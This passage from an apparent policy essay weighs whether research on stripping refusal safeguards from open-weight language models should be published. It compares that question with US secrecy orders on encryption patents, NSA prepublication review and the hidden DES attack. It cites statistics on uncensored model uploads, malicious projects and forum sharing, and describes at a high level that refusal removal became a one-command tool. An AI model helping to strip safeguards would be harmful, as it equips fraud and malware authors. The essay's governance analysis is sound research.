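The closest evidence concerns a ready-made tool for removing refusals that appeared in November 2025. Before then, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), removing them required a working knowledge of a model's internals. The tool reduced the work to a single command. Not counting repackaged copies, people uploaded an average of about 89 new edited models a month to Hugging Face in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.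 The number of people or groups who had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

This is what one would expect from the Goldilocks zone. The tool automates the kind of edit that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024, and for more than a year after their paper, only people with some expertise could make much use of that edit. But the paper was still a step towards the tool. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that publishing a result without code often prompts further work that makes the result easier to apply.

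The tool can't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new edited models in early 2026, which suggests that people made about 150 a month with other methods, well above the earlier average.

10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects based on edited models on the code-sharing site GitHub. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. New projects increased from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began to accelerate in mid-2025, before the tool existed, and coincided with improvements in a service that makes models easy to download and run. The number of people using edited models therefore seems to depend more on how easily they can get a finished one than on how many people make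 them.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that criminals are interested. The researchers found 32 listings related to models without safeguards on three underground forums, where experienced members were giving newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building alternatives to paid criminal services. They also identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, although their definition was broad enough to include some models that were never trained to refuse. One of these has the highest download count in the study, more than 19 million.

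Attackers share knowledge with each other on the forums, which could support either side. If forum members already pass on good instructions, $p_0$ is higher and a new paper changes less. But they may be passing on what they learned from published research, in which case a paper's contents reach people who would never have read it. Lin and colleagues show that misuse happens but don't establish where the knowledge came from.

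Authors who claim that a paper has no effect on misuse are guessing, as are critics who claim a large effect, because there is so little evidence. The claim that tools and edited models affect misuse more than papers do is somewhat better supported.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Some researchers defend publication with a rule from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) writes that this principle "applies equally to AI safety". Young argues that safeguards are only a "speed bump" if anyone with the model's weights and a tutorial can remove them.

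Young is right that refusal training in an open-weight model fails Kerckhoffs's test, but that doesn't make publishing the failure harmless. Kerckhoffs advised cipher designers to assume that the enemy will learn the method. He did not claim that telling the enemy about a cipher that fails the test does no damage while people still rely on it. Refusal training does slow some people, as a speed bump slows some drivers. In the model above, it may be what keeps $p_0$ at 2%, and a publication that shows how to remove it raises the share to $p_1$.

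The larger difficulty is that a downloaded model has no equivalent of a secret key. In RSA encryption, the receiver has a private key that the attacker lacks, and can generate a new key pair if it leaks. When a developer releases a model's weights, the attacker has a complete copy and can change any part of it. Hiding a secret in the weights would not help, because the attacker would have that too.

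Knowledge that developers filter out of the training data is perhaps the closest equivalent to a cryptographic key, because an attacker with the full weights still has to find it elsewhere. But a good key is impossible to guess and easy to replace, whereas the missing knowledge may be available in a library. Once someone has collected it and retrained the model, they can share the result.

Kerckhoffs's principle suits hosted models much better than open-weight models, because the attacker does not have the weights. It would be reasonable to ask the developer of a hosted model to build safeguards that hold up even when outsiders know how they work, and to let researchers publish on those safeguards after the developer has had a chance to fix any flaws.

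### Knowing what not to trust

Publication can also help when nobody can fix the flaw. It may persuade a developer not to release a model's weights, and it can keep a government from writing rules that rely on safeguards that do not last. Qi and colleagues warn that flawed tests create a "false sense of security" that can affect both kinds of decision, and they note that US policymakers had already begun to suggest such safeguards for managing open-weight models. In the University of Waterloo's announcement, Hossain drew a similar lesson for governments that buy AI systems for health care or fraud detection, and called for more rigorous assessment before they buy.

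This is the best argument for publishing research on open-weight models, because a decision not to release the weights could prevent more harm than any later fix. It also means that $d$ doesn't have to come from a technical defence.

The case for publication is strongest when people still believe the safeguard works. In 2024, researchers published claims that two new methods could withstand extensive retraining, and anyone relying on those claims needed to know they were too broad. But any developer who reads the literature has known for years that ordinary refusal training is easy to remove. Demonstrating this on another model is unlikely to change a release decision unless it shows something new about how capable the altered model is.

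Researchers can warn a developer without releasing everything they have. The developer needs to know that the safeguard fails, how badly, and under what conditions, with enough evidence to believe it. An edited model adds little to that. Whether to release code is harder to decide. Qi and colleagues could find the weaknesses in the earlier tests only because both teams had released their models, and the original code let them repeat the same tests. Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench as an open toolkit so that others could test new defences in the same way, but it necessarily contains working attacks that an attacker can run as easily as a developer can.

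## Secrecy orders on cryptographic inventions

Researchers who study how to remove AI safeguards choose for themselves what to publish. Inventors who apply for US patents can lose that choice. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, even if the inventor has never worked for the government or received its funding. In 1978, the government used this power on several American inventors of encryption devices.

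A patent gives an inventor the exclusive use of an invention for a limited time, and in return the public gets a full description of it. A secrecy order suspends both the exclusive right and the disclosure. Congress first allowed such orders in 1917, for wartime only. A 1951 act extended them to peacetime, but Congress never explained why they were needed then, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

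### From application to secrecy order

Patent examiners with security clearances compare every new application with lists of sensitive fields supplied by the defence agencies, and show the agencies any that match. In fiscal 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 of them to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already bore security markings, mostly from government bodies and their contractors. The other 43 covered unmarked applications, whose applicants were more likely to be surprised by an order.

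If an agency concludes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the patent office must issue a secrecy order. Rene Tegtmeyer, an assistant commissioner at the office, called its role "basically ministerial" in the committee's hearings, also titled *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981). The office can tell an agency that somebody has already published the technical content, and in 1979 the agencies dropped 15 orders for that reason. The Act gives the decision to the head of the agency, but in the Defense Department, officials of much lower rank had come to make it.

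Once a secrecy order is issued, the applicant may not tell anyone about the invention who did not already know of it. The standard text, which the Society of University Patent Administrators (1978) circulated, also required the applicant to warn people who already knew of the invention about the order and its penalties. If those people were foreign, the applicant instead had to keep quiet about the order and report their names to the patent office. Wilful disclosure carried a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both, though by 1980 the government had never prosecuted anyone under this provision. An applicant who published, or who filed abroad without permission, could also lose the US patent.

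An order lasts for one year, and the patent office must renew it if the agency says that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Act suspended the one-year limit during a national emergency, so the emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force without review until March 1979.

An inventor who objects to a secrecy order can petition the patent office to rescind it, and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Between 1958 and 1980 only three appeals reached the Secretary, and the patent office rescinded each order before the Secretary decided. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the patent office expected only about five requests for rescission a year. It forwards them to the defence agency concerned, so the inventor is largely asking that agency to reverse its own decision.

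The Act also grants a right to compensation for damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention. The House Committee on Government Operations called this right "more illusory than real". Defence officials had requested more than 41,000 orders since 1940, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945 and had rejected ten of them. The department held that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only possible customer and chose not to buy. Inventors with civilian customers had to prove what the invention was worth without being free to show it to buyers. Claims occasionally succeed. In 2015 two inventors settled with the Air Force for $63,000, according to *Invention Secrecy*, a document collection from the Federation of American Scientists.

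### George Davida's encryption device

With support from a National Science Foundation grant, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, designed a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. He signed the patent rights over to a university-affiliated foundation, which filed a patent application in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The order carried the threat of a fine and a prison term, but included no reason, end date or explanation of how to appeal.

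Davida could hardly have obeyed the secrecy order. He first heard of it in a telephone call, while several students waiting to see him listened to his side of the conversation. His department may already have sent a technical report on the device to anyone who asked for one, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He was supposed to name the people he had sent the report to, which would have involved his colleagues. He also worried that he might have to prove he was not the source of a leak.

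The university's chancellor wrote to the head of the National Science Foundation for help. Before he could reply, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story, and within days newspapers across the country had it. On 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice rescinding the order. Howard Bremer, patent counsel for the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, wrote in the Society of University Patent Administrators letter that they had not used any of the formal remedies. As far as he could tell, the university administration's contacts had got the order lifted.

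Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called the order a bureaucratic error. The material had already appeared in the open literature, and a middle manager had been able to request secrecy without anyone checking the decision. Inman added a review by a more senior committee. But he thought the complaints about academic freedom were unfair, because Davida had sought a patent. If Davida had published in academic journals instead, Inman said, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

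This is an odd defence of the system. A journal article would have given foreign governments the same information, probably sooner. The order depended on Davida's wish for a patent, which had no bearing on how dangerous the device was. (Davida remained a critic of the NSA, and later opposed even a voluntary review of papers.)

### The Seattle voice scrambler

At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order against three Seattle engineers, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller. On 20 October 1977, they had applied for a patent on an inexpensive scrambler that would stop outsiders from listening in on telephone and radio conversations.

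The NSA seems to have found this a difficult decision. A reader's comment on the blog *Schneier on Security* (2021) quotes a declassified history of the agency, according to which its research and communications security directorates saw no need for secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, who headed communications security, argued that it was too late "to close the door" because many unclassified systems already used spread spectrum, the scrambler's technique of spreading a signal over a wide range of radio frequencies. The operations directorate wanted an order. With his staff divided, Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

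Rosenblum was making the marginal-risk argument from inside the agency. Inman's rule instead puts the burden of proof on those who favor release, because it keeps an invention secret whenever experts disagree. That is defensible when a mistaken release could do great harm and a mistaken secrecy order would do little, but the harm from a mistaken order fell on the inventors rather than on Inman's agency.

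Inman also said that the scrambler had gone through his new senior review. This doesn't quite fit his description of the review as a response to the publicity about Davida, because the two orders were nearly simultaneous. Either way, more senior reviewers did not prevent an order that the agency gave up within six months.

Nicolai protested publicly and accused the NSA of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy. The patent office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, when the engineers had nine days left to apply for patents abroad. Inventors normally have to do so within a year of their first application. The engineers received their American patent in February 1980. Inman complained to Congress that their publicity agent had used the order to advertise the scrambler, since buyers could assume that a device the NSA wanted to restrict must be good.

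### The 1987 order on zero-knowledge proofs

Nine years later the patent office tried to silence researchers who were not American and had not done the work in the United States. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir (one of the three inventors of the RSA cipher), of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had developed a practical form of zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret without revealing anything about the secret. An identity card could use this to prove that it is genuine without giving a forger anything to copy.

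Bruce Schneier describes what happened next in his textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The three researchers applied for an American patent in July 1986. In January 1987, three days before the agencies' usual six-month review period ended, the patent office issued a secrecy order at the Army's request. The researchers had already presented the work at conferences in Israel, Europe and the United States, but the order required them to warn every American who had heard about it and report every foreigner who had. Because the researchers were Israeli, those foreigners included most of their colleagues.

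Other academics and the press learned of the order, and the patent office withdrew it within two days. Shamir and others believed that the NSA had quietly arranged the withdrawal, though the agency made no comment. If they were right, the agency with the most expertise in cryptography had to step in to undo an order that another part of the government had requested.

### Orders that lasted

Publicity helped Davida, Nicolai and Shamir, but many secrecy orders get no publicity. A week after the Seattle engineers applied for their patent, Gerald Ross applied for one on a way to protect radar from jamming. He received it in June 2014, almost 37 years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

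In cryptography, most of the lasting secrecy orders covered the government's own work. In 1980 the NSA had seven orders in force. Four covered inventions that William Friedman, its most famous cryptologist, had made between 1933 and 1944, alone or with a colleague. The government filed no patent applications for its most important cipher machines and kept them secret. Congress passed special laws to pay Friedman and two other inventors $100,000 each.

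Secrecy can be worthwhile when an adversary lacks the knowledge and is trying hard to get it, as in a wartime case from another field. Otto Halpern and his colleagues developed a coating that made objects hard to detect by radar. In October 1945 an analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's radar laboratory advised keeping the patent applications secret, because the Allies had followed Germany's attempts to make such a coating and knew they had fallen well short. The secrecy order on Halpern's application remained until 1959, and he received $305,000 for the government's use of the invention in the meantime. The relevant knowledge for Davida's device, by contrast, was already in print.

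At the end of fiscal 2014, 5,520 secrecy orders were in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports the patent office's figures for later years:

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
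| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

*Your patent sucks*, a video on secrecy orders, gives a later total of 6,543 and counts 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. Little of this growth comes from the NSA, which requested no new orders from 2020 to 2023 and only two in 2024, when the Navy and the Air Force together requested 281. Of the 356 orders issued in 2024, 145 were of the mildest kind, which mainly restricts exports and leaves the inventor free to use the information in other ways.

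### What secrecy cost

The best evidence on the drawbacks of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued them on more than 11,000 applications, then lifted nearly all of them at the war's end. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, the economist Daniel Gross (2019) compared fields of technology that received many orders with fields that received few. He found that inventors moved away from the heavily restricted fields, and that the orders held back commercial use of the inventions and reduced later work that built on them. But he also found signs that the orders largely kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

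Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2023) studied orders under the 1951 Act in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* and also found that secrecy was followed by much less work building on the invention. The gap persisted after the orders ended.

A drop in work that builds on safeguard-removal research could prevent the development of ready-made removal tools, but also of defences such as filtered training data, which grew out of earlier removal papers.

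### Why the Act cannot reach safeguard-removal research

The Act applies only to people who file patent applications, and researchers who remove safeguards have little reason to do so. They post a preprint, which is a paper shared without waiting for journal review, and often release code with it. No official sees either beforehand. The patent office keeps an application confidential while the agencies study it. Even so, Davida's order took about six months to arrive, while modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the model's release.

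Secrecy orders are also harder to enforce against researchers abroad. The order on Shamir's group had some force because they wanted an American patent and could lose it. A researcher in Canada or China who never applied for one has nothing comparable at stake. Even if an order stopped an American from publishing a removal method, someone elsewhere could publish a similar one, and anyone could apply it to weights they had already downloaded.

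If the Act affected AI safeguards, it would probably restrict people who build them rather than people who bypass them. A company might patent a new safeguard because it can sell or license one, but it has much less reason to patent a way around safeguards. Davida and the Seattle engineers were also trying to protect information, and they came under the Act because they had a product they wanted to patent.

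Congress could write a broader law that covered papers and code. In a 1978 interview with the journal *Science*, Inman indicated that the NSA would like powers similar to those the government had over atomic energy research, where it could classify private work. Such a law would face constitutional objections, and it would need officials who could recognise a dangerous result before it was posted. Even at the NSA, which knew more about cryptography than anyone else in the government, the directorates could not agree about a voice scrambler.

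Secrecy orders have worked best on inventions that the government had paid for and that few people knew about. Some AI research fits that description, such as government-commissioned tests of dangerous capabilities. But a government that pays for research can set conditions on publication when it awards the money, without waiting for a patent application.

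## Grant conditions and voluntary review before publication

By 1980 the US government was paying for much of the cryptography research that worried the NSA. The Defense Department's research agency funded a major part of it, according to *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981). Other researchers had grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that supports basic research. These grants gave the NSA a way to influence publication even when nobody applied for a patent.

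### Control through research grants

In 1975 a researcher with an NSF grant asked whether only the NSA was allowed to fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction. Two years later, Wallerstein writes, two NSA representatives visited the NSF, and an NSF official agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review. The official said the NSF would not accept a recommendation against funding unless it came with reasons.

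Grant reviewers have to predict results from a description of planned work. The NSA reviewed and approved one of Ronald Rivest's early proposals, and he used the money to develop the RSA cipher. In *Keeping Secrets*, Corrigan-Gibbs quotes an internal NSA history whose writers complained that the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". They suggested that the agency would have tried to stop the grant if it had spotted the threat.

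In the summer of 1980, NSA director Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Leonard Adleman and Rivest. He warned that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and proposed that both men ask the NSA for funding instead. According to Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the NSF then told Adleman that it could not fund the cryptographic part of his work for "national security reasons", and Inman telephoned him to offer NSA funding. Adleman protested because he feared that the NSA would classify whatever it paid for.

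The NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) records that a White House-level decision kept both agencies funding the research.

The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 with a new clause. Adleman had to tell the NSF immediately about any results that might require classification and hold off publishing them for up to 60 days while the NSF reviewed them. If the government classified the results, he had to help it secure all the related notes and papers. The NSF could not classify results itself, but a presidential order required it to refer possibly sensitive ones to an agency that could.

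MIT, where Rivest worked, refused this wording. It thought the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research and was unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF negotiated different terms, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than nine months after Adleman got his.

The 60-day limit was an improvement on Davida's secrecy order, which had no end date. But the clause relied on researchers to recognise which of their results might be sensitive, and they had little guidance. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Martin Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which areas of cryptography he should avoid, and that its staff would not tell him.

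A funder can also control research by rejecting proposals, and outsiders may never notice. Inman secured a commitment from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Funders often do not have to explain a rejection, so the effect of that commitment is hard to judge.

Grant conditions bind only people who need the grant. A funder could set terms for a large university project, but removing safeguards is cheap enough that many people can do the research without outside funding.

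### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The NSA also wanted to see papers by researchers it had no financial leverage over. Inman first sought a law restricting cryptographic research, similar to the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's historians called his bill "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might affect individual rights and academic freedom. Inman then turned to voluntary review.

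In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They did not seek security clearances, so they never saw the evidence for the NSA's concerns. They accepted as a working hypothesis that some restrictions were needed.

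The group first considered a mandatory system, in which researchers would have to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, before publication. It rejected this, partly because it could not assess how much secrecy was needed and partly because researchers seemed more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Early in 1981 it recommended a trial that worked as follows:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies, decides which research areas the scheme covers, and invites authors to submit their manuscripts.
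2. Authors send a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returns it promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it proposes, and explains them as far as is feasible.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the President's science adviser appoints three.
5. The author and the journal decide what to do. Neither has to take part in the scheme or comply with a request.

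According to Landau, the committee's decisions did not bind the NSA either, so an appeal could produce only a second opinion from people with security clearances. The scheme was less voluntary than its rules suggest, because the NSA made clear during the group's meetings that it was considering asking Congress for the power to require review. That gave researchers a reason to make the voluntary version work.

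George Davida was the group's only dissenter. He thought it too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. He suggested that the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". A committee advising the NSF also opposed the scheme, calling it "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to damage American research.

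The professional societies gave the NSA's requests limited support. The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise them without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) encouraged authors to submit papers to the agency but did not check whether they had.

### What the review found

When Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and judged that two had implications for national security. Both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. By 1984 authors had submitted about 200 papers, and the NSA had challenged nine. Authors modified six of these and withdrew the other three. The NSA therefore objected to between 4% and 5% of papers at both dates.

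The compulsory scheme that Davida feared did not come about. An ACM panel report (1994) found that the two-year trial was still running after 14 years, that the NSA had made few requests, and that the research community had seen no long-term chilling effect. Landau had found no early sign of one in grant applications to the NSF, where cryptology proposals rose by 10%, the same increase as in other areas of theoretical computer science.

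These figures show that researchers found the scheme tolerable, but they are much weaker evidence that it protected anything. The NSA saw only what authors chose to send, and anyone who expected an objection could choose not to submit. The contents of the challenged papers are also not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes mattered. Inman later said that the harm was smaller than he had feared, but he attributed this to low demand for encryption outside governments rather than to review keeping important results out of print.

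The NSA was not satisfied with the scheme either. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through. It also disliked reviewing manuscripts while journals were considering them, because journals send manuscripts to other experts and several people might have a copy before the NSA reached a decision. Hellman made a similar point about any attempt to restrict papers, saying that researchers would give 100 talks before they submitted anything for publication.

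The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the scheme was still in effect, but Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both may be right if the procedure formally remained in place after most authors had stopped using it. The NSA still reviews manuscripts, but its *Prepublication Review* page exempts material that contains nothing about the author's connection with the agency or the wider intelligence community, and nothing learned through that connection.

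### Ralph Merkle's paper

In 1989 a paper became public in roughly the way the NSA had feared. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose adviser had presented their work at the 1977 symposium, was now at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and had designed ciphers that ran quickly as ordinary software. The national standard for civilian use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), had been designed for special hardware. Merkle estimated that in software DES was inherently five to ten times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software.

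Xerox showed the paper to government officials because it wanted a licence to export a program. Markoff (1989) reports in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that, according to company executives, the NSA reviewed the paper and preferred that Xerox not publish it. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of any review and that its voluntary review programme approved about 93% of the papers it received.

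Xerox did not publish the paper, but Merkle had already given copies to colleagues for comment, and one of them passed it to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant. On 13 July Gilmore posted it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, which carried it to more than 8,000 sites worldwide. In the accompanying message, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), Gilmore pointed out that the work was neither classified nor government-sponsored, and that Xerox had distributed copies without conditions for months before the NSA heard of it. Gilmore faced no criminal charges, and Xerox decided not to sue.

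Gilmore also alleged that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. A Xerox vice-president denied this and called the matter a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure. Outsiders can't settle who was right, but the allegation points to a weakness in any voluntary scheme. A company that sells to the reviewer may lose sales if it refuses a request, even when the law and the scheme's rules allow it to refuse.

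Merkle had not asked Gilmore to publish the paper, and he sent the sites a short letter disagreeing with Gilmore's action. Even if Merkle, his employer and the NSA all preferred a different outcome, it made no difference once Gilmore had a copy and no reason to cooperate. Researchers who withhold an edited model or code have the same problem if they share it informally with colleagues. The problem is worse for an edited model because the recipient can use it immediately.

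### Sixteen years of silence about an attack

One passage in Merkle's paper concerned the S-boxes of DES, the tables that the cipher uses to scramble data. Their designers had kept the design criteria secret. Merkle saw no particular reason to suspect a hidden trap door, but thought it would be better to publish the criteria. Five years later, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) explained that the criteria had been kept secret because the tables protected the cipher from an attack the public had not known about.

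A team at IBM, including Coppersmith, developed DES around 1974. The cipher scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of a secret key using exclusive-or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. It then looks up the result in the S-boxes. An attacker can't trace a single message far through the rounds, because unknown key bits affect every lookup.

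The attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, avoids this by using two messages that differ in a known way. If $a$ and $b$ are the parts that enter an S-box and $k$ is the part of the key, then

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b.$$

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs without knowing either input. Some output differences are more likely than others. For one input difference that Coppersmith discusses, only eight of the 16 possible output differences can occur, and one of them occurs a quarter of the time. The attacker can work out bits of the key by following the most likely differences from round to round over a very large number of message pairs.

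IBM's team knew this by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to make such patterns very unlikely to survive all the rounds. As a result, the best published version of the attack needs about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key. Coppersmith considers this infeasible in practice.

The government published DES in full, but after discussions with the NSA, the team kept the attack secret. It would have worked against many other ciphers, and they thought revealing it would weaken an American advantage over other countries. Outside researchers began to discover the idea in 1988. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, followed by Shamir and Eli Biham.

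The secret therefore lasted about 16 years, far longer than the silence over Merkle's paper. Few people knew it, most of them worked for one company, and they had no need to send it to referees. They had also protected their own cipher before anyone used it, so users of DES lost little by not being told. Other people did lose something. Murphy's target was FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, whose designers could not have learned about the attack from the open literature. The silence also fed years of suspicion that DES contained a deliberate weakness. (Coppersmith wanted to dispel that suspicion and had helped to design the cipher, so he was not a neutral witness, but the strength of DES against the attack supports his account.)

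An AI developer could do much the same with a hosted model. If its staff discovered a new way past safeguards, they could fix their own model and tell nobody, leaving other developers exposed. The method probably wouldn't stay secret for 16 years, though, because so many people are looking for ways to remove safeguards.

### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

The Reagan administration set a general rule for government-funded research in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985. The directive followed a National Academy of Sciences study, which had found that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that little of it came through universities or open scientific communication.

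The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government is to classify the work. Each agency must decide whether to classify research before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its existing awards periodically. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work, except as the law provides.

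This rule is much clearer than the clause in Adleman's grant. Researchers know from the start whether they may publish, and can turn down the money if they object to the terms. A 60-day hold on unclassified results would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy for research it funds under contract, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

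The exception for existing laws left a large loophole, however. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon pointed out that export laws, which had caused much of the original dispute over scientific information, still applied to unclassified research.

For safeguard-removal research, the directive would work best where the danger is predictable. A government that commissions an attempt to extract weapons knowledge from a model can classify the project before it starts. The directive is less useful for a study like Arditi's, which set out to understand how refusal works inside a model and found an easy way to remove it. An official reading the proposal could miss the danger as easily as the NSA missed it in Rivest's. The directive also covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't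 apply to a company testing a rival's model or to a hobbyist.

### Whether voluntary review would work for AI papers

Wallerstein listed the features of cryptography that had helped the Study Group's scheme, but did not try to decide whether other fields could copy it. The field was small, with fewer than 100 papers a year, and few of those papers caused a problem. Most researchers in the field were working colleagues. The NSA was technically competent and used cryptography itself.

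Safeguard removal extends beyond a small field of colleagues. Its papers have no settled count, so a direct comparison with cryptography's 100 a year isn't possible. At least eight appeared in 2026: the studies led by Winninger, Young, Hadetskyi, Kuo, Hossain and Fasano, plus *From Latents to Wires* and *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* The true number is probably many times higher. Paper review would also miss many of the 1,055 or more people and groups that 10a Labs counted as producers of edited models, since they may never write a paper.

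Any count also depends on how the field is defined. Walling and colleagues saw no clear, objective standard for deciding when work was closely enough related to cryptography to justify restricting it. Landau asked whether the NSA would want to suppress research on factoring whole numbers, which schoolchildren learn to do, because RSA is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard. AI has an equivalent problem with research on how models represent and use information. This research can show how to remove a refusal, but researchers also hope to use it to make refusals more robust.

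The workload would depend on what reviewers had to read. If submissions arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and each review takes a time $W$, the average number under review is

$$L = \lambda W.$$

At 100 papers a year and 60 days each, the NSA would have had about 16 manuscripts under review at once. People uploaded about 338 new edited models a month in early 2026. If each review took 60 days, nearly 670 models would be under review at any time. Reviewers could keep up only by ignoring most models or spending very little time on each.

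Timing would also be harder. The Study Group could ask authors to submit to the NSA and a journal at the same time because journals took months to publish. AI researchers usually post a preprint first, so a review would have to finish before then. This would delay the preprint, and authors worry that somebody else will publish first.

Whether problem papers are rare depends on what counts as a problem. Every safeguard-removal paper describes a weakness, so a reviewer who objected to any description of one would be banning the research. Reviewers might find few cases, as the NSA did, if they objected only to papers that gave attackers a large new advantage. If most authors are right that their papers add little, review would matter mainly for the occasional breakthrough.

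But reviewers would have to recognise the breakthrough. Arditi and colleagues thought their 2024 paper did not substantially change the risk, and a reviewer might well have agreed. The ready-made tool that appeared in November 2025 may have mattered more, but the scheme would have covered it only if its developer had submitted it for review. A developer who wants to make removing safeguards easy for everyone has little reason to do that.

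### Who could review the papers

Government AI institutes are the most obvious candidates to review papers before publication. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test advanced models, so they could probably judge how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. They could also explain their objections more fully than the NSA, which could not always give its reasons without revealing which ciphers it could break.

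AI institutes also differ from the NSA in what they know. The NSA made and broke ciphers, and it had known about differential cryptanalysis long before academic researchers published it. An AI institute does not run the models whose safeguards are at stake, and it may know nothing relevant that a paper's authors don't. It would often have to reproduce a result before it could say how serious it was, which takes time.

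Many authors would want a reviewer to be independent of the intelligence agencies, because the reviewer receives working attacks before anyone else does and a government might want to use them. Congress faced a similar issue in 1987, when it made a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, responsible for security standards for federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. Legislators thought the NSA was the wrong agency for the job. The bureau, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also houses the US AI institute.

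The separation did not hold well. In 1989 NIST and the NSA agreed that a joint working group would review security techniques for these systems before NIST made them public. Critics quoted by ACM thought this violated the intent of Congress. A civilian reviewer that lacks expertise or staff may pass difficult cases to an intelligence agency, so an AI institute would need enough specialists of its own.

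Foreign researchers would still have little reason to submit papers for review. An American institute could ask a laboratory in China to delay a paper, but it would be asking to see an unpublished attack and could offer nothing in return. The British and American institutes could share the reviewing, which would cover more authors but not those least willing to cooperate.

Developers know their own models best, and the developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw that a paper describes. But a paper is also most likely to embarrass the developer, who could use a veto over publication to block a finding that mainly hurts sales by calling it dangerous, or could approve a damaging paper about a competitor. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers already obstruct good-faith safety tests, so researchers would have reason to distrust a veto. The developer of an open-weight model has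 an even weaker claim to a veto, because a delay would not help it repair copies that people have already downloaded.

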